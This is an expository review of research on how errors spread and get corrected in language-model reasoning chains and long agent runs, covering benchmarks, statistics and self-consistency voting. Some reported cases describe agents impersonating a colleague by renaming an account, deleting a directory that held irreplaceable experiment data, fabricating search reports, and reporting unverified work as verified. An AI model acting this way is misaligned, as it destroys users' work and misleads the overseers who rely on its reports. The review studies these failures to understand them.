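The size of a numerical error made almost no difference to how often it reached Gemma's final answer. On multistep arithmetic, 68.1% of errors reached the answer when Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, and 66.4% did when they doubled it.

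The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people labelled a sample of continuations by hand, including 60 drawn at random from all three benchmarks. They judged that 24% of the random BIG-Bench Hard continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The human figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU shrank.

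### The reasoning-trained model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. Few planted errors reached its final answers, even on benchmarks where its accuracy was poor. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking learned through reasoning training.

Jia and Mu may be right, but their experiment made recovery easier for this model. Reasoning models of this type first write a long thinking section and then a shorter solution for the user. They planted their errors in the solution. If the thinking section was still in the context, the model only had to copy the correct answer it had already worked out. The sample was also small, at 1,603 continuations, and included only solutions with at least four steps.

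Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and coding. They started the model's thinking section with an unhelpful passage, rather than altering one step. Some passages were empty rambling, some solved an unrelated question, some solved a slightly different version of the question, and some attempted the right question but reached a wrong answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes supplied the wrong attempts. The thinking section stayed open after the passage, so the model could change course.

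Accuracy fell with every kind of passage, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. When Yang and colleagues asked directly, the larger models could identify unrelated passages almost perfectly, but the same passages lowered their accuracy when they appeared in the models' own thinking. Similarly, in the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 recognised most of its false claims once it saw them separately.

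Yang and colleagues then tried prompting the models to recover. Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the planted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong solution or a full-length solution to the altered question. Even then, accuracy in those two cases reached at most about half its normal level.

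More capable models did not always recover better. When the planted passage was the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these openings. In 29 of them, the model re-examined its reasoning but checked only steps within the wrong problem and did not detect that the problem had changed.

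The two experiments gave models very different amounts of correct text. In Jia and Mu's chains, everything before the altered step was correct, while the only correct text Yang and colleagues' models had was the question. These models could still have started again from the question, so a lack of information can't fully explain their failures.

### Mistakes that models make themselves

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied unaltered reasoning chains from small open models. They used GPT-4o to check the chains for seven kinds of failure, including invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps, and counted how often a chain with at least one failure still ended in the right answer.

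| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered from a failure more than twice as often as other models on two of these benchmarks, but less than half as often on the third. For both groups on all three benchmarks, most chains with a failure ended in a wrong answer.

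These percentages are rough. One of the seven failures, the lucky guess, is a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning, so by definition it counts as a recovery. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer when it labelled the chains, so it may have been more likely to flag faults in those with wrong answers. A chain can also contain one failure but reach a wrong answer because of another.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied natural errors in 484 chains that had reached a wrong answer. They found thinking traps in 89% of these chains, defining a trap as an early wrong commitment, such as a false assumption, that the model's later checks and new attempts fail to correct. The share ranged from 93% for a 4-billion-parameter model to 80% for one with 120 billion. Because the sample included only failed chains, the 89% doesn't measure how often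 an error leads to a wrong answer, and a chain with a wrong answer almost has to contain an unrepaired mistake. The figure does show that the mistake was usually a commitment that shaped the later reasoning, and only occasionally something like a late slip in arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues' larger dataset, which has one chain from each of four models on every problem, allows a rough estimate of how often a model reaches the right answer after a wrong commitment. Exactly three of the four models solved 200 of the problems, so at most 200 of the chains on those problems ended in a wrong answer. The language model that did the labelling marked a wrong commitment in 313 of the chains on those problems, so at least 113 of the 313, more than a third, must have reached the right answer anyway. The true number may be higher, because Chen and colleagues discarded 406 chains from the whole dataset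 as inconsistent. These had a wrong commitment, no visible correction and a correct answer, as a silent bypass would.

### Going back to before the mistake

When a wrong answer follows a wrong step, the step may have caused the failure, or the problem may have been too hard for the model anyway. One way to find out is to remove the step and let the model try again from there.

Chen and colleagues restarted chains from just before the point where they predicted the model had committed to an error. Between 14% and 18% of the new continuations were correct, depending on the model. When they kept the error and restarted later, where the model was already questioning its work, between 7% and 10% were correct. Removing the error therefore worked better than leaving the model to correct it, but more than four in five continuations still failed. Some of the predicted positions may have been slightly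 too late, which would have left part of the error in place. Still, it looks as though the models would often have failed on these problems anyway.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, reached a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. They went back to the last valid step before each failure and sampled several alternative continuations. In a little over 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so the model could solve those problems but had made a wrong step.

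Zhu and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply where the reasoning first went wrong. After that, the chains tended to continue for a long time, with steps that made sense individually but depended on the error. Their figures don't show how often a model recovers, because they counted a step as invalid only if it prevented a correct answer, which excluded mistakes the model later repaired.

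The clearest measurement comes from *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which used 131 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from the question alone, 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong chains, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of one of its correct chains.

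Starting from the opening of a wrong chain therefore lowered the model's usual success rate by about a quarter, and longer openings lowered it further. The drop at 30% probably understates the effect of an actual error, since some of the wrong chains may not have contained one by that point.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's ability to recover from a wrong opening is partly separate from its general ability. A version they trained on problems of medium difficulty became slightly more accurate from a fresh start, but lost 16.9 points after a wrong opening, compared with 12 for the original model. Two versions they trained to continue from failed openings lost only 6.5 and 3.3 points. These versions also gained less from a correct opening, about 12 points instead of 20, so they seem to have become more likely to abandon good reasoning as well as bad.

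### Are early errors worse than late ones?

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that late errors do the most damage, contrary to the usual view that early errors do because more steps depend on them. They altered numbers and operators in GSM8K chains written by Qwen2.5-7B, which normally solved about 96% to 99% of these problems, and had the model continue. Their main results are below, arranged by how many steps were left after the error.

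| Steps left | Altered step | Planted error | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 4 | Number | 14.6 points |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | Number | 29.6 points |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | Operator | 17.9 points |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | Number | 51.7 points |
| 0 | 3 of 3 | Operator | 56.8 points |
| 0 | 2 of 2 | Operator | 44.0 points |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues call this late-stage fragility and suggest that a model becomes committed to its reasoning as it goes on. A simpler explanation is that after the last step the model only has to report the result. If the baker's last step is £48 − £20 = £31, the model reports £31. This explanation fits the results well, since altering the second step caused a drop of 44 points when it was the last step and about 18 when one more followed.

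Their evidence for a steady rise before the last step is weaker. An appendix to the same work reports nearly equal falls of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points when numbers are altered at steps 2, 3 and 4, respectively. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, and on their own they would show almost no effect of position.

Jia and Mu found the reverse trend in Gemma. Errors planted a quarter of the way through reached the answer 33.5% of the time, against 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. They measured nearly the same thing as Zhang, Wu and colleagues, because all their chains had originally ended in a correct answer, so every wrong answer lowered accuracy. But they planted no errors beyond the three-quarter mark, so they rarely tested the final step, where Zhang, Wu and colleagues saw the greatest damage. Also, only about a tenth of their main sample came from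 GSM8K.

The number of remaining steps also explains part of Jia and Mu's trend, but in the opposite direction. Errors with one or two steps left reached the answer 19.7% of the time, compared with 41.0% for errors with nine or more steps left. When Jia and Mu looked only at errors with three or four steps left, the trend from early to late disappeared, with rates of 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%. The late errors in that group came disproportionately from BIG-Bench Hard, so difficulty also affected the comparison.

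Other research finds that natural errors tend to start early, which is a separate question from how much damage they do. Zhu and colleagues report that over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain, and Chen and colleagues place 44.4% of traps in the first fifth. Both measure position as a fraction of the finished chain, which makes errors look earlier than they are if failed chains are unusually long. An error at step 10 is halfway through a 20-step chain, but only 20% of the way through if the model continues to step 50.

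Chen and colleagues' evidence from natural errors supports the view that late errors do more damage than early ones. When they resampled from points after a trap, the model escaped 16% to 20% of the time if the trap was in the first fifth of the chain, and 10% to 11% of the time if it was in the last fifth.

In a short arithmetic chain, an error in the last step is the most likely to reach the final answer, because no later step can correct it. For earlier errors, the evidence doesn't support a general rule. More remaining steps give an error more chances to spread but also give the model more chances to recover, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the task.

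### Why planted errors may be easier to escape

With Gemma, between 4% and 41% of planted errors reached the final answer, whereas between 59% and 94% of the chains with natural failures in Nyandwi and colleagues' text benchmarks ended in a wrong answer. The models and tasks differ, but the choice of questions alone could produce a gap this large.

Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions it makes a mistake 2% of the time and recovers from 95% of its mistakes. On the hard ones it makes a mistake half the time and recovers from 10%. It will make 18 mistakes on easy questions and 50 on hard ones, and recover from about 22 of the 68, or a third. Now an experimenter plants an error in every chain that ended correctly. About 954 chains did, all but 55 of them on easy questions, so the model recovers 90% of the time. The model is just as likely to recover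 from a planted error as from a natural one on the same question. The overall recovery rates differ only because the planted errors are mostly on easy questions, while most of the natural ones were on hard questions.

Planted and natural errors may also behave differently on the same question. A planted 68 replaces a 64 that the model wrote itself, so the model will probably get 64 again if it redoes the subtraction. A model that wrote 68 unprompted may well get 68 again. A natural mistake that comes from misreading the question will also tend to agree with the model's earlier steps, whereas a planted error contradicts the correct steps before it.

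Planting an error can also make it more harmful than it would naturally be. When Jia and Mu inserted confident statements of a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K chains, the model wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the statement as its final answer. They left that result out of their headline figures. The unrelated passages in Yang and colleagues' experiment are also artificial, since a model would rarely start solving a different problem on its own. The researchers planted them because natural errors are hard to locate, or even define, in a long chain of thought.

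None of these studies compares a planted error with a natural one at the same step of the same question. Kim and colleagues come closest, because they used wrong openings that the model itself had produced on questions it could solve. Planted errors are a more realistic test of errors that come from outside the model, such as a false search result or a faulty tool output, and Jia and Mu had such cases in mind.

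## What one mistake does to a long task or an autonomous agent

The baker's chain has five steps, but an agent may take hundreds, so a mistake can affect more later steps. An agent can also send messages and change files, so a mistake can do damage outside the chain of thought. Engineers who build critical computer systems expect some parts to fail, so they aim for fault tolerance, a system's ability to deliver a correct result even when some of its parts or steps have failed.

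A fault-tolerant system has to detect errors, keep the damage from spreading, and return to a correct state. A bank's database, for example, can reject a transfer that would leave the accounts inconsistent, hide half-finished transfers from other users, and restore an earlier copy of its records.

A plain chain of thought provides very little means of detecting or containing a mistake. If the model writes 72 − 8 = 68, the decoding process doesn't check the arithmetic, so the mistake comes to light only if the model happens to write that it is wrong. The 68 also stays in the context, so a later step may use it even after the model has written the correct 64.

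An agent's mistake can also do damage outside the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing detected the misdirected message, and every later turn relied on the false belief that Alex had received it. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

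### A running sum

Long tasks can fail because a model plans badly, lacks knowledge or slips while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure only the slips by supplying the plan and the knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. In one example with two words per turn, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are −64 and −32, so the new total is −39.

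Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and telling them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start.

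Accuracy fell from turn to turn, but inherited errors were not the reason, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that reported 60 instead of 57 in the example would get credit for −36 on the next turn. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

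The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that goes up by one at every step. The models kept the counter correct over stretches where the running sum fails.

### Errors in the history

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

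The models in the main test were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, and got steadily worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from worked examples, and larger models are better at that.

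Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. This was harder to test because changing only the answer would make it contradict the reasoning above it, so Sinha and colleagues generated artificial reasoning to go with the wrong answers. The Gemma3 models still became less accurate.

With thinking enabled, however, Qwen3 models had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern and more inclined to get the right result, or that it may have helped that the software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the words, which were all still in the context.

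The evidence from Sinha and colleagues is narrower than their conclusion that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning. It covers one family of models, and they planted the errors in earlier answers, outside the current thinking. When Yang and colleagues planted wrong attempts inside the thinking section, reasoning models lost much of their accuracy. A reasoning model may therefore ignore a wrong answer from an earlier turn but still follow an error in its current thinking.

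Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than about six words at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results are from 2025, and all three of these thinking models have since had successors.

### Voting, checking and forgetting

Sinha and colleagues also tried to reduce self-conditioning without retraining the models. In one test they sampled several totals from Gemma3-12B at every turn and kept the most common one, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would. Accuracy improved only slightly, much less than with step-by-step reasoning. One likely reason is that every sample is generated from the same history, so any bias from earlier mistakes affects all the votes.

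They also tested a verification prompt that told the model to check its previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. Gemma3 models using a chain of thought did better at first, but the checks took up so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner and their accuracy collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved. Their checks were long and often went wrong, sometimes because the models made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

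Removing older turns from the context worked better. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. This helps contain errors because a mistake that is no longer in the context can't make new ones more likely. It suits the running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. But an agent that kept only its last ten turns could lose an instruction or a test result that it still needs.

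*LEAD* (2026) found that breaking a long task into isolated steps made models more reliable than just shortening the context did. But complete isolation left a model unable to recover from an error, so *LEAD* proposes a method that lets the model see some of the neighbouring steps.

### Mistakes outside the transcript

A mistake in the running sum exists only in the text, but an agent's mistake can also leave behind a wrong file or a sent message, which deleting the text doesn't undo. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the agent's record and the state of its environment separately, and found that a clean record does harm if the environment still contains the mistake. For example, if an agent sends the baker's customers a wrong bill and a developer then deletes the message from the agent's history, the agent has no reason to send a correction.

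Keeping the failure in the record can also do harm. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models made a software tool call that failed, and the transcript recorded the call and the error message. All six became more likely to write the same call again. With greedy decoding, they repeated it word for word on 19% of the test items, though they had never written it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, and the error message made little difference. This looks like a literal form of self-conditioning, though larger models may make better use of error messages.

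Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues admit that judging steps in such tasks is subjective. The resemblance doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

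### What followed the first error in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied the mistakes in 2,518 agent runs and released their labels as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Agents used a computer through a text terminal in 1,851 of the runs, fixed problems in real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The runs in the first two groups averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Most of the models dated from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

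Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a step as an error only if it was a decision by the agent, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. A run counted as recovered if the agent still solved the task.

The annotators found a first error in 1,122 runs, and the agents recovered in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the error in its reasoning, according to a language model that read the transcripts. The last step looked correct in about 84% of failed runs, so the failure usually wasn't visible at the end.

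The types of error that most often started a failure differed from the most common types overall. Mistakes in reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first errors. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first errors but 45% of all errors. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a program is installed and then issue a series of commands that fail. New errors fell from 58% of the errors in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, and the rest resulted from earlier ones.

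In 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive error, and Rahman and colleagues think these runs went wrong gradually.

Agents also repair many mistakes, even in runs that eventually fail. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had people mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or about 7.6 per run. Apart from the one error in each run that caused the failure, there were 331 errors. Agents later repaired 62% of these, and 31% lasted to the end. The remaining 7% were harmless, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

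These figures are compatible with TRAVERSE's low recovery rate. Qi and colleagues excluded errors that made runs fail, which makes repair look more common, while TRAVERSE counted only mistakes that led away from a solution, which makes it look rarer. Agents seem fairly good at fixing small mistakes and much worse at abandoning a wrong plan.

### Does a wrong step cause the next one?

In TRAVERSE's software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. An error was therefore about 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one in software, and 11 times as likely in computer use. This correlation doesn't mean that the first error caused the second.

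Suppose that 90% of runs are on easy tasks, where each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and 10% are on hard tasks, where the chance is 50%. Within a run, each step is independent of the one before. Across all runs, a step is then wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, about 12 times as often. This happens even though no mistake in the example causes another, because an agent that gets a step wrong is probably on a hard task.

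In real runs, earlier errors surely cause some later ones, but the ratio combines different kinds of cause. If an agent edits the wrong file and then runs three commands on it, all four steps may count as wrong. This is error propagation, and it can happen even if the agent is no more prone to new mistakes than before. Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, would be an additional effect.

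Better evidence of causation comes from studies that hold the task fixed. Sinha and colleagues did this by choosing which errors appeared in the history. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite an analysis by Lee of repeated runs by the same models on the same tasks. After a tool call that departed from the usual route to a solution, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. This substantial effect supports the view that mistakes lead to more mistakes. But such departures are not always errors, so we can't use the result to determine how much of TRAVERSE's ratio is causal.

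### What feedback changes

After a first error, agents in TRAVERSE still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. In runs where annotators found no error, agents solved roughly three quarters of the software tasks and about half of the computer-use tasks, according to the counts that Rahman and colleagues publish. A first error therefore hardly lowered the agents' chances in software but lowered them a lot in computer use.

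Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software work, tests reveal mistakes and show whether a correction has worked. The agents' own reasoning missed the error in 76% of the software runs, but the tests often made up for that. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it.

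Noticing the mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether agents recovered. In the software runs whose reasoning could be judged, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it. In computer use, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Pooling all the runs would make noticing look harmful, an example of Simpson's paradox, because most of the noticing happened in computer use, where recovery was rare either way.

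A verification prompt that only gets a model to flag an error may therefore achieve little. The comparison isn't conclusive, because software and computer-use tasks differ in more than their feedback, and nobody ran the software agents without tests. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated world where they have to survive, found a similar divide. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but struggled with long sequences of work when no error message prompted them.

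Feedback also covers only what the tests examine. One agent in TRAVERSE ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. A safety audit of all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Recovery in TRAVERSE means that the agent solved the task, even if it didn't repair everything it damaged.

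### Where agents' mistakes begin

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer questions. They had the language model Claude read each run and identify the earliest mistake that led to the final failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of the runs, the mistake was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent fabricated something, such as a report of a search that never took place.

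For 88 of these runs, people had marked the step that decided the outcome. Claude chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier steps were usually plans or lists of facts that already contained the false assumption that the step marked by people relied on.

The pattern differs in customer service and programming, where Qi and colleagues labelled 486 failed runs and found that the critical error often came in the middle or later. Agents in those tasks spend many steps gathering information before they decide anything important, so they have less to get badly wrong at the start.

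The most useful finding in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is that agents rarely acted on evidence of their mistakes. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

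Wang, Wen and colleagues also report that some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but that no response completely removed the mistake. A typical response was to make a new plan that was still based on the false belief. This result is weak evidence about how well agents repair mistakes, because the study includes only failed runs and, within them, only mistakes that contributed to the failure. These criteria would almost always exclude a mistake that an agent had completely repaired.

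The study has other weaknesses. The researchers hand-checked the 11 runs in which Claude placed the mistake later than people had, but they report no systematic human check of the full set of labels. Contrary evidence is also easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed. Some failures had a cause outside the agents' reasoning. In one source collection, 26 of 58 runs ended after a content filter blocked the model, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

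Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's state from just before the mistake would have been enough in only a minority of cases, 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

They illustrate the value of repair with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by a mistake, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 64% do.

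In the two-state model, the share of correct chains settled at a constant level because every wrong chain could still recover. With the third state, some runs are lost for good at every stage, and even with a 25% chance of recovery, only about 1% survive 1,000 steps. For an agent that can do irreversible damage, recovery delays failure, but reliable work over thousands of steps also requires a way to prevent the damage.

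### Agents that finish a week's work

Agents nevertheless complete much longer tasks than they did when most of the models in TRAVERSE were new. METR usually measures this by the 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

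To estimate roughly what this implies about mistakes, suppose an agent takes one step for every minute a person would need, which makes 2,400 steps in a 40-hour week. If no error were recoverable, a 50% chance of success would require 99.97% accuracy per step. TRAVERSE's software runs had a 3% error rate after correct steps, and at that rate an agent would practically never complete 2,400 steps without an error. Today's agents must therefore make far fewer mistakes, recover from most of them, or both. We can't tell which from time horizons alone.

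A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that users can rely on an agent for a week. If success fell with task length as in Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 13 hours and a 99% chance of finishing one of 35 minutes. The true figures could be higher or lower, since Ord's curve is only a rule of thumb.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent equal progress. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

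The gains also vary by type of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This fits the pattern in TRAVERSE, where agents recovered most often when they could use tests to check whether a correction had worked. But training could produce the same difference, because reinforcement learning is easier to apply to work that a computer can check. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same model the same long task with and without feedback along the way.

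## The case for self-consistency

Self-consistency relies on sound chains agreeing with each other more often than faulty ones do. It doesn't stop a mistake from spreading through a chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a replacement for greedy decoding, which produces only one chain.

### Sample, extract, count

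The method has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step, with or without worked examples.
2. Sample N chains independently at a temperature above zero, so that they can differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain and return the most common one.

If a_i is the final answer of chain i, the method returns

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

where 1[a_i = a] is 1 if chain i gave the answer a, and 0 if it gave another. For arithmetic questions, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference, because the model gave its chains very similar probabilities whether they were right or wrong.

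Suppose a model writes five chains for the baker's problem. Two reach £28. One writes 72 − 8 = 68 and ends at £31, one takes a dozen to be 10 and ends at £19, and one forgets the ingredients and answers £48. The vote returns £28, which has two of the five votes. Voting doesn't make any chain less prone to error, and the 68 still makes every later step of its chain wrong. The vote only prevents £31 from becoming the final answer.

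An answer can also win the vote when some of the reasoning behind it is flawed. When Wang and colleagues asked PaLM whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, it answered yes under greedy decoding. Two sampled chains correctly answered no, but one of them used slightly wrong population figures.

### The arithmetic of voting

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, traces the method to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes n, the chance that the majority is right is

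P(majority right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k chains are right. With p = 0.6 and five votes, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct chains are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to about 68%. If p is below one half, extra votes make the result worse.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win without a majority. The last column of the table shows a case where £28 has a 40% chance in each chain, six wrong answers have 10% each, and ties are broken at random.

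| Votes | Two answers, 60% right | Two answers, 40% right | 40% right, six wrong answers at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 60% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 86% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99.9% |

The two 40% columns differ only in how the wrong answers are spread. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) explains that sampling estimates the distribution of the model's own answers. More votes make the estimate more accurate, so the result settles on the answer the model is most likely to give.

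The number of votes self-consistency requires to pick the correct answer depends on the gap between that answer's probability and that of the most likely wrong answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number grows roughly as 1 over the square of the gap. If the correct answer has a probability of 40%, it takes about 11 votes when the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 10%, and more than a thousand when it has 37%.

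Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for Effective and Efficient LLM Reasoning*, separate what extra samples can fix from what they can't. They treat an answer's share of the votes as the model's confidence in it, and calculate the expected squared error of that confidence:

error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives the answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Adding votes shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends only on the model. For £28, which the model gives 40% of the time, the first term falls from 0.24 with one vote to 0.006 with forty, while the second stays at 0.36. The vote can still be right, because £28 only needs more votes than any other answer.

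The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much voting could help on long chains. Under LeCun's assumptions, a model that gets 99% of its steps right completes 91 steps without an error about 40% of the time. If its wrong answers were spread as in the last column, 15 votes would raise that to 86%. In the best case for voting, no two faulty chains give the same answer, so two correct chains are enough to win. Getting two takes 2/p samples on average, where p is the probability that a chain is correct. That is about 41 samples for a 300-step chain and about 830 for a 600-step chain. Voting therefore makes longer chains feasible, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially, doubling with every 69 additional steps.

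### The results of 2022

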